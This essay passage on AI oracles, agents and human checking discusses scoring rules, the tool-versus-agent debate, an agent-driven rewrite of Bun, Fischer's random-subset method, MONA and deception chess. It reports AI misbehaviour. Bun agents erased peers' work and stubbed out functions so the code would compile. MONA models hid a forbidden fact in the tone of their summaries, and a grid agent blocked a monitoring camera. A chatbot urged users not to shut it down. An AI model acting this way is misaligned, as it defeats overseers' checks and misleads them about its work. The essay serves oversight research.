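Oesterheld and colleagues instead count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have read it, which in the firm's case means two-thirds. They proved that under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest in this sense. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.1.

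When there are only two possible outcomes, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events can create a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as they like. The closer they want it, the more unequal the rewards become. In the researchers' example, an expert is paid millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. The researchers also proved that no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors when there are three or more outcomes.

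They found that other ways of training do lead to honest forecasts. Developers can treat the results of the last forecast as fixed, adjust the next forecast to match them, and repeat. For the firm, a forecast of 10% leads to an 18.5% chance of failure, a forecast of 18.5% leads to 25.7%, and so on until the figures settle at two-thirds. The oracle gains nothing by steering anyone, but the firm is now far more likely to fail than if nobody had published a forecast. Christiano had asked, in the discussion of Armstrong's contest, why it would be bad for ordinary training to settle in this way. His concern was powerful AI working against people, which this process need not produce, though the firm's owners might still prefer an oracle that makes no forecast.

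Forecasts can also state what would happen under each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever officials do. Such a forecast is also more useful than a single figure to a manager comparing options. But it gives the forecaster a new reason to mislead, which Hudson illustrates with an example from earlier research. Suppose plan A gives the firm a 50% chance of survival and plan B gives it 25%. Under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, if the oracle reports both honestly, the firm chooses A and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If the oracle falsely reports 20% for A, the firm chooses B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

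Hudson's remedy is to make at least two predictors compete by scoring each one on how much more accurate it is than its rivals. Steering the firm towards a predictable plan then does not help a predictor, because it makes the rivals' task easier too. In simple experiments, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate, and models that had already learned to do so stopped. The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can fail even when a forecast for each response has a single correct answer. They propose either tying the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's interests or using a rule that estimates the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it leads to.

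By 2026, researchers had several partial solutions but no rule that works for every question. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people but tries to stop the oracle from choosing which forecast to give. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, so an oracle that picks one is also choosing what happens to the bank. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. If announcing a range has no more extreme effect than announcing a single figure within it, the range for the firm would run from 10% to two-thirds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the related Scientist AI proposal, in which training never rewards a prediction's effects and separate, audited code chooses among self-fulfilling answers.

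To calculate such a range, the oracle needs to know how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because researchers can only observe how people react to the forecast they received. If the newspaper prints 10% and the firm fails, nobody can tell from that failure whether the firm would have survived had the newspaper printed nothing.

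## 2016–2026: How advisers were turned into agents

Research on oracles assumed that developers would want AI systems that only answer questions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) argued that such systems would lose out to agents, because waiting for a person's approval takes time and money, and because a system that can choose its own actions learns and reasons better than one that can't.

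### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Branwen's example is a program that trades shares within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time it takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of trading.

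In the cloud-bill example, checking all 40 commands takes a person 200 minutes. What the company gains by skipping the check depends on how fast the agent is:

| Agent's working time | Time with human check | Time without | Speed-up from skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 400 minutes | 200 minutes | 2 times |
| 50 minutes | 250 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 times |
| 10 minutes | 210 minutes | 10 minutes | 21 times |

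The check takes the same time in every row, but its share of the total time grows from half to nearly all. The pressure to drop human review therefore increases as AI improves, even if the reviewers are as good and as cheap as before.

People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the game to several programs and chose among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people contributed little beyond preparing openings.

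Another of Branwen's examples is YouTube, which had been recommending videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It switched to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for the results of its actions. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher said this could "lead the users toward a different state" and called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still decided what to click, but the system now chose recommendations for their later effects. Competition can thus change how a system chooses its output even when the output looks the same.

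### Learning by choosing

Branwen's technical argument is about what a system does before it gives its answer. A pure tool learns from a fixed set of data and then makes its best guess, while an agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on each problem and which experiments to run.

A system that chooses its own data can learn from much less of it. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It needs roughly 1,000 random tests to get within about a degree, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. More generally, choosing the tests reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε). Branwen cites this result from research on active learning, in which a system requests the examples that would teach it the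 most.

His example of experiments is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. It first reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in a collection of human games. Playing against itself then made it better than any human, partly because it reached positions that had never come up in those games. A program that has studied only human games can fail against very bad strategies, because people rarely play them and so it has never seen the right reply.

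Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, so if it has enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool. The proof does not show that agents are as safe as tools, because an agent that can limit itself to answering may still act.

If human review were free and instant, the argument about speed would no longer apply, although the chess example would still count against letting people overrule a better player. The technical argument would still hold, because it concerns how a system learns and computes before anyone sees its output. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the finished system has to carry out its own recommendations. AlphaGo had to play millions of moves to become so strong, but it could then have suggested moves to a person. Branwen's point applies to the search in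 Karnofsky's program but doesn't settle the choice between "report" and "execute".

Real-world experiments are the exception, because the system has to act to learn from them. For example, a system could find out which snapshots matter by deleting a few and seeing whether anyone complains.

Karnofsky partly accepted the technical point in 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that with reinforcement learning, it may be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had earlier guessed that people could generally make a system's workings transparent, but now thought deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made this extremely hard. He still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

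### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler doubted that economic pressure would lead to a single powerful agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One of these services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do everything a general agent could. Drexler argued that companies and armies want particular tasks done and don't need an agent with broad goals of its own to do them.

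Separate services also give people more places to check the work. For the cloud bill, one service could list the snapshots, another could propose deletions, and a third could look for data that has no other copy. A manager would then choose among the remaining proposals. Drexler expected such checks to work even with superintelligent systems, provided the systems were diverse enough to be independent.

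He answered the argument about speed by saying that people can oversee work without taking part in every step. While the work continues, they can set objectives and judge results, or watch for danger and intervene. He applied this to basic AI research, whose products need not affect the world directly, and expected people to be more closely involved in applications.

Drexler accepted that AI would take over decisions in which speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles. Strategic decisions usually leave more time, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer it as an option. Even a leader in a hurry could pick from a short list of good options.

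The cloud bill example shows a weakness in this division of labour. A manager can spend all day on the strategic choice of whether to delete old snapshots, but that deliberation protects the backups only if the options presented mention them.

Drexler also proposed scoring advice as if people had already accepted it, to remove the reward for manipulating them. But he warned that competition between developers could bring that reward back. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most popular advice may be the most appealing rather than the most useful.

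Drexler thought AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expected someone to build them unless others actively prevented it. In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the 2019 report for leaving out foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. The critique still credits Drexler with expecting millions of AIs instead of one huge unified system. However, foundation models weaken his safety argument because services built on the same model may share its mistakes.

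### A rule that auditors could check

Steve Byrnes responded to Branwen's economic argument in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. He agreed that people would always be tempted to build something more powerful and less safe than an oracle, but argued that the same is true of any safe agent, since its precautions also limit what it can do. He concluded that society will have to agree to stop somewhere, and he thought an agreement to stop at oracles would be easier to keep than the alternatives.

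One reason was that turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent should take more work than removing the restraints from a cautious agent. A rogue employee might only have to delete the code that makes such an agent ask for permission. Byrnes also proposed a simple rule for general AI systems, that they may only display pixels on a screen. Outside auditors would have some chance of verifying compliance with this rule, whereas they could argue endlessly about whether an agent's impact was low enough. If oracles proved too weak, people could ask them for help designing better oracles or safe agents.

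Byrnes assumed that researchers had already found a way to make oracles honest and free of manipulation. He had low confidence in his argument from the start, and in 2022 he added a note saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. He admitted that the technical barrier to turning an oracle into an agent was probably not very high. Tallinn's master program suggests that the conversion could take a few lines of code.

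The pixel rule also does not guarantee human control, since an employee could run a displayed script without reading it. One reader of the post similarly objected that people may technically remain involved without making much difference.

### From chat to commands

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a program that replied to users in text. In March 2023, an independent developer published Auto-GPT, which repeatedly prompted OpenAI's model for the next step towards a goal and carried it out, much as Tallinn's master program would have done. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its Claude models operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. It released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands, in February 2025. A year later, it was replacing many of Claude Code's requests for user approval with automated review.

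In April 2023, shortly after Auto-GPT appeared, participants in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* revisited the 2012 dispute. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, yet it was "extremely non-agentic". Addison had expected such capable systems to need more agency, and was tempted to call the dispute a draw. The commenter Habryka disagreed that AI lacked agency, because the models predict what people write and people pursue goals. Some users had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them not to shut it down.

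Daniel Kokotajlo thought the default path clearly led to agents, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He said he would count himself as very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people, even though nobody had deliberately held them back. Another participant, RobertM, considered the distinction largely irrelevant to safety. He argued that if a system makes better plans than people do, what matters is the goal of those plans, and that even if the developer doesn't let the system act, users will quickly add that ability.

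On LessWrong's copy of the question, one answer credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the generative AI boom but judged that Branwen was winning, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Another commenter pointed out that these models showed a good deal of common sense. A robot run by one would probably fill a cauldron when asked without flooding the room, unlike the over-literal machines in older stories about AI risk.

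Branwen's economic forecast has been more accurate than his technical one. Companies did turn advisers into agents once the models were good enough. But the models first became broadly capable by predicting text, without choosing their own experiments. In a later addition to his essay, Branwen took this as evidence of a different danger, because GPT-3 could already imitate agents well despite being trained only to predict text.

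### A million lines in eleven days

Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do this by hand. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

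The agents translated about 48,700 lines of the original a day. At the busiest times, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added just over a million lines. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would have needed more than eleven and a half days to read them, longer than the translation took.

Sumner read many passages side by side in both languages, but most of the checking was automated. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, they found code that would have released the same memory twice. The Rust compiler, which rejects certain kinds of mistakes, reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. The new version also had to pass Bun's existing tests,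 which make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

Sumner mostly supervised the process instead of the code. When he saw a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions. Two minutes into the main translation, some agents were running commands that set aside or erased other agents' work, so he prohibited those commands. Later, he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile. Some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but didn't do what the functions were supposed to do. Sumner also limited how much memory and processing power the tests could use, because asking the agents to restrain themselves wasn't enough, but the machine still crashed several times.

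He decided whether to accept the result himself. Once all the tests passed on six platforms, he confirmed that they had really run, tried some commands and merged the code. Merging did not release it to the public, so he could still fix or abandon it. Claude Code began using the new version in June. Simon Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun version and the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

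The checks missed at least 19 new faults, which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, a line of code that ran a safety check also added a file to a list. Zig always ran this line, but Rust left it out of the version for users, so a feature broke in that version but still worked in the developers' version. Someone comparing the Zig and Rust code side by side could easily have missed this too.

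Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied a day later in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He asked why anyone should trust the tests to catch faults in a million unreviewed lines when they had failed to catch so many in the old code. He also disputed that Rust deserved the credit for Bun's improvements, arguing that Zig had long offered the technique Sumner credited for the gain in speed and that the developers could have made the program smaller without changing languages.

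Kelley's objection is strongest against the claim that the new code is free of bugs. The tests were better suited to the narrower question of whether the new program did what the old one did, which matters most for a translation. A program written from scratch would be harder to check this way, because it would have no old version to compare with and perhaps no tests. "Unreviewed" is accurate only if it means that no person read all the code.

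The project resembles Drexler's services in some ways. Sumner made the strategic choices, including which language to use and whether to translate everything at once, while agents with separate roles did the work and reviewed it. But the writers and reviewers were copies of the same model, so they lacked the diversity Drexler wanted in independent checks. The tests were more independent because people had developed them for the earlier version.

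This case also fits Branwen's arithmetic. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year translating Bun by hand, and would have kept fixing its bugs one at a time instead. Having people read all the translated code would have removed much of the advantage that made the project worth doing.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

Despite these advantages, some researchers want developers not to build the most autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) divide AI systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which functions to run, when and how, from a set that people have defined. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, beyond limits that people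 have set in advance.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025) opposes building agents that can write and run their own code, mainly because developers can no longer block a dangerous action by leaving it out of the program. The paper also predicts that mistakes will build up over many steps and that individually harmless actions will combine in harmful ways. An agent with access to private accounts can expose more information if an attacker takes control of it. To show the value of human judgement, the paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems, which gave them independent evidence that someone approving an agent's commands may lack.

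Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the case for full autonomy, whose supporters hope it will help people understand human intelligence, compensate for human error, or solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even an AI with general human-level abilities should remain under some human control. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although they say greater autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient. They based their conclusions on a review of research, products and news reports, and did not measure how much harm systems at different levels of autonomy cause.

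Coding agents also make the proposal's boundary hard to apply. Sumner's agents wrote and ran new code, which would put them at the highest level, but they worked within limits he had set and could not release the result themselves. If such limits make an agent semi-autonomous, the proposal permits a project in which nobody reads most of the code. If they don't, it rules out a kind of software that many programmers now use every day.

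The physicist Anthony Aguirre drew the line differently in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He saw the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and called for powerful AI tools that don't combine all three. A reader of Byrnes's post had already objected that stopping at such a line would be difficult, because a company that has profited from each upgrade to its AI will argue that the next one still leaves the system narrow and under control, especially if holding back would help a competitor. Another reader suggested restricting access to large numbers of computer chips, which governments can track more easily than code. That reader noted that the restriction could backfire by leaving unused computing power that would make later progress more sudden.

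## 2021–2026: Which plans and answers people can check

Under proposals that stop short of full autonomy, a person decides which of a system's plans go ahead, so they need to be able to recognise a bad one. From 2021, alignment researchers debated how often people could do this. Some argued that the most effective plans for a hard task tend to be dangerous no matter who carries them out.

### Plans chosen because they work

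If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to succeed, many plans near the top would begin by acquiring money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any large project. Few would do so in ways people would accept, because human values are complicated and the ranking ignores them. The danger comes from choosing a plan only for its chance of success, so an oracle that prints the top plan has the same problem as an agent that carries it out.

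A careful user could read the plans and reject the harmful ones. Supporters of the argument replied that some harmful plans wouldn't look harmful, and that users might have to reject an enormous number before reaching a good one.

Sceptics pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to chess programs, which beat grandmasters by searching for whatever wins and harm nobody. But a chess program considers only legal moves, and an adviser that also knew about the world outside the game might find a more reliable way to win. In one participant's example, the adviser tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, then come back for another plan. The grandmaster assumes that the player knows about his affair and deliberately loses. The player could ask the question without knowing that it was blackmail.

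The sceptics accepted that very capable agents might behave like this, but doubted that the first AI able to do a useful task would have to, since a system can play excellent chess without considering blackmail. One participant guessed that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how closely it involves the outside world. On this view, a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, but probably couldn't build a billion-dollar company. Nobody could say where between such tasks the danger begins.

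The claim that most successful plans involve seizing power is an intuition, since nobody has listed the possible plans to check. The plans a system suggests also depend on how it produces them, and one that imitates human planners will mostly suggest what people would. A weaker claim is harder to dispute. If a ranking leaves out something people value, some plans will rank highly because they sacrifice it, like the plan to delete the only backups in the cloud-bill example.

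### Is checking easier than finding?

Yudkowsky (2022) went further in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that no output of a superhuman AI could both save the world and be made safe by having people check it first. His argument concerns "pivotal acts", actions drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. If people can't already perform such an act, a plan for it must rely on something the AI knows and they don't, so they can't work out from their own knowledge everything the plan would lead to. If people could fully understand an AI's plans in a field in advance, he argued, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field.

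His example was an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for one wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know. This shows that people can't always check a design by reading it, but they could still build the machine, switch it on and feel the cold air. They would learn less from a trial about its wider effects. In the twentieth century, manufacturers used common refrigerants for about four decades before chemists worked out that these gases could damage the ozone layer.

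Paul Christiano replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calling Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in almost every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He also rejected the assumption that a single act has to save the world, arguing that AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as progress in alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risk. People could check each contribution separately, which is much easier than checking one plan with worldwide effects.

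John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) disputed Christiano's view of checking. Wentworth expected that if he researched any one item in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or desk chair, he would find faults that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He hadn't noticed such faults when he bought these items because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He expected people who delegate alignment research to AI to miss faults for the same reason.

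Commenters pointed to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Wentworth answered that most real problems don't belong to this class, because nobody can write the test a solution must pass. He couldn't, for example, write a test that identifies the best refrigerator for him. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a particular model was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. If he hired a contractor to write part of an app, describing exactly what he wanted in a formal language could take as much work as writing the code.

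Other commenters thought he was asking too much. They argued that a buyer with an hour to spend doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, and that people gain enormously from relying on work they could not have done themselves. One commenter noted that a good code reviewer rejects anything they can't follow, or asks for a simpler version. That leaves cases where the reviewer is sure but wrong, which the commenter thought were rare with a good reviewer and could be survived by a system designed to tolerate errors.

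Christiano and Wentworth apply different standards. Checking can be easy enough to make delegation worthwhile on average and still miss the one fault that ruins a company. The manufacturer of an ordinary product may also neglect a fault that buyers don't notice, but a powerful search can specifically favour plans whose faults the reviewer doesn't notice.

### How search wears down a check

Suppose the company in the cloud-bill example asks for many plans and a manager reviews them. Of the plans the system generates, 80% have a flaw that the manager can see, 19% are sound and convincing, and 1% are bad but convincing. The chance of getting at least one bad but convincing plan rises quickly with the number of plans, if the system generates each one independently:

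| Plans generated | Chance of at least one bad but convincing plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

This does harm only if the manager chooses such a plan. If the manager picks at random from the convincing plans in a large batch, the risk is about 5%, because one in 20 convincing plans is bad. The risk stays the same if the batch grows from 500 plans to 5,000.

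The risk is much higher if the manager chooses the most convincing plan. A bad plan can promise a larger saving with no visible drawback because it doesn't have to leave the backups alone or admit its costs, as a sound plan does. If bad plans always look best, a manager choosing from 500 plans picks a bad one 99.3% of the time. The manager judges any single plan as well as before, but choosing the most convincing one favours the plans that the manager misjudges.

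This can happen without anyone reading 500 plans, because a developer who trains a system on a reviewer's approval also selects for whatever wins approval. *AGI Ruin* makes the same point about a detector that looks for bad intentions in a model's internal workings. Training that penalises whatever the detector finds selects partly for better intentions and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect.

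A check that isn't used to select the plan avoids much of this. If an engineer sees only the winning plan and looks up every snapshot it would delete, the plan wasn't selected for having errors that engineer tends to miss. This works as long as the company doesn't keep generating plans until one passes the engineer's check too.

### Accepting only a random few answers

In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) proposes a way to limit the choices of an oracle that is very good at finding answers but may secretly favour harmful ones. Its users decide what counts as good enough, then accept only answers that meet that standard and belong to a small random subset of all possible answers. They can define the subset with a randomly chosen hash function, a formula that turns any text into one of *m* numbers. If they accept only texts that produce one particular number, about one possible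 answer in *m* is in the subset, and they can easily check whether a given answer is.

Suppose *S* answers are good enough and *D* of those are dangerous. Fischer's proof implies that the chance that the subset contains any dangerous answer is at most *D*/*m*, and the chance that it contains no good-enough answer is at most *m*/*S*. For example, suppose a trillion scripts are good enough and 1,000 of them are dangerous. If *m* is ten million, the chance that the oracle can offer a dangerous script is at most 0.01%, and the subset still contains about 100,000 good-enough scripts.

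The method depends on dangerous answers being extremely rare. Fischer thinks they are, because a plan to take over the world is very hard to devise. If 1% of the good-enough scripts were dangerous, users could at best raise *m* until only about one script remained, which would amount to drawing a script at random with a 1% chance of getting a dangerous one. This is still far safer than letting a hostile system choose.

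One reader objected that many plans are dangerous because of what they leave out. In his example, a company asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan involves renting servers and storing results, including copies of the oracle, in a database. The company inspects dozens of versions and finds nothing suspicious. By the next morning, strangers have downloaded the oracle, because no version of the plan included changing the database's default password. The oracle could leave out this step without trying to deceive anyone, because securing the database doesn't help cure cancer.

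Fischer agreed that his method doesn't prevent such omissions, but thought people could deal with them more easily, since they would be defending against accidents and other people instead of a superintelligence. In this case, they could keep the oracle offline and carry out the plan on other machines. The reader replied that people had connected language models to the internet despite similar advice. Deleting the backups is closer to the reader's example. If "good enough" means only a lower bill, a large share of the good-enough scripts may delete something important, so choosing one at random would give little protection.

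The method can also fail if its users grow impatient, because they may lower *m* and try again when the oracle gives no answer. Fischer warns that an oracle could withhold safe answers until its users have lowered *m* enough to let a dangerous one through.

### Approving steps instead of outcomes

Developers can also change which plans a system learns to look for. If they reward every plan that achieves its goal, they will reward harmful ones, and if they reward plans that look good to a reader, they encourage misleading ones. In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action an overseer would rate most highly instead of the one that leads to the best result. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind and tested it.

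MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise

reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

while MONA favours actions that maximise

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. To make this estimate, the overseer can spend weeks on research, hold a prediction market or ask the agent for an explanation, but must not look at what the action led to.

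Suppose an agent first lists the data that a company must keep, then writes a script to cut the cloud bill. The overseer scores the list, and an automated test later scores the script by how much it saves without deleting anything on the list. With made-up scores, the difference looks like this:

| First step | Score for the list | Later score for the script | Ordinary total | What MONA counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
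| Full list | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Short list that omits the backups | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the short list because a short list makes the next step easier. Under MONA, the later score doesn't count towards the choice of list, so the agent has no reason to omit the backups. This works even if the overseer wouldn't notice the omission.

In a similarly structured DeepMind experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA earned a lower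 measured reward but did better on the separate tests, although both methods used the same scores.

In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. A monitor penalised summaries that revealed one fact the model was supposed to ignore. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the fact through the tone of the summary, which the monitor didn't catch. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on the fact, and its score was about as high as possible without using it.

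The researchers also built a simple grid world in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The episode is supposed to end when a camera sees the first box fall. An agent that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both boxes into the hole. The agent trained with MONA did not block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent sometimes needed to plan a few steps ahead to finish the task, but it could still do well without blocking the camera.

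In another version of the loan experiment, the team based its approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden signal returned. The overseer therefore has to approve a step based on whether it seems good, without looking at its results, even though this means ignoring useful evidence about whether it worked.

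This is a drawback when the results are trustworthy. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that rewarding individual steps reliably leads to the best final outcome only if no action with a worse outcome ever ties for the highest total step reward. An overseer's approval can easily break this condition. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have had difficulty teaching it. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems and intends it for AI far more capable than people.

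MONA also doesn't stop a system from cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, some models wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add in a blog post that each step of a harmful sequence could look best at the time. In the cloud example, deleting the first of two backups at command 12 could look sensible, and so could deleting an "old snapshot" at command 27.

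Developers therefore have to choose how large each step should be. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately. In the cloud bill example, a single command is probably too small, since its identifier means little by itself, and all 40 commands may be too many. Deleting one server's old snapshots might be about right, if the overseer can see what they contain.

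MONA is meant to make an agent's plans resemble ones that people would understand and approve, which would also make them easier to review. But all this approval happens during training, and the finished agent may act without asking anyone, so MONA doesn't give people a chance to refuse a particular plan.

### Advisers who want the player to lose

Researchers can use chess to study advice from a system that is better at a task than the person it advises. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed giving a player a single, randomly chosen adviser that is far better at chess than the player or the opponent. The adviser is either friendly, with the goal of making the player win, or deceptive, with the goal of making the player lose. The player knows how likely each type is, but not which type the adviser is.

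A deceptive adviser has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly later, because the player would stop listening if the moves were obviously terrible. Finding such moves requires understanding how people see the board. A friendly adviser may have to recommend weaker moves that the player can understand, because the best move may look strange and the player can't rely on the adviser's assurances when a deceptive adviser could say the same things.

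The researchers wanted to train programs to play all the roles and see when the advised player ignores the advice. It would be worse news for oracles if the player ignored advice whenever the chance of a friendly adviser was below 40% than if it did so only below 20%. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice and could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so the researchers could tell whether the advice made a difference.

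They noted that players in hopeless positions would follow almost any advice. Suppose a player who always follows the advice wins 90% of games with a friendly adviser and none with a deceptive one. A player with a 50% chance of winning alone should follow the advice only if the adviser is more than 56% likely to be friendly. For a player with a 5% chance, the threshold is below 6%. By the same reasoning, someone running a company close to bankruptcy could follow an AI's plan even if they had little trust in it.

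People later played a version of this game without training any AI. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a first game in which a player with three human advisers faced the chess program Komodo 12. Zane was the honest adviser, and the other two were trying to make the player lose. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told the advisers in private.

One of the dishonest advisers later described suggesting a king move that the player and both other advisers thought was terrible. The adviser felt unable to withdraw it because nobody had shown exactly how it lost, and an honest adviser wouldn't give in to people who might be lying. By then, the player barely trusted this adviser. So disagreement between advisers can expose bad advice even when the player couldn't have found the fault alone.

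In a second game, the player was new to chess, and the honest adviser had to explain some of the notation during the opening. A commenter thought that a team of honest advisers would have paused the game for a few minutes to explain the notation properly. When advisers may be lying, though, the player can suspect that a suggestion to pause is a trick.

These games had few players, and the advisers were human, so they don't show how often a far superior AI would succeed. Chess is also easier to judge than many real decisions, because everyone agrees on the rules and on who won. *AI debate* invited more people to take part by publishing chess positions with written debates between two imaginary AIs.

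### Proofs, proteins and readers

In 2026, AI produced many answers that people could check more reliably. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

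Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and from what has already been proved. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Generating thousands of failed attempts doesn't weaken this check unless one of them exploits a fault in Lean. People still have to read the formal statement of the theorem, because Lean doesn't check whether it means what the mathematicians intended. The statement can be only a few lines long, even if the proof runs to hundreds of pages.

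In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) described mathematical software as a primitive oracle for one subject and wanted to connect it to proof checkers. They noted that writing a proof for a checker was often harder than writing even the most rigorous ordinary proof, so engineers mostly used the method for hardware and critical software. AI can now do much of the work of writing these proofs.

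The other 55% of the manuscripts, about 400 papers, depend on expert readers to check them. A reader can miss a sign error on one page that undermines everything after it. Lean would reject a step that relied on such an error, unless the wrong sign was in the theorem's statement. Experts can judge things that Lean can't, such as whether a result is interesting or answers the original question, but they need time for each paper.

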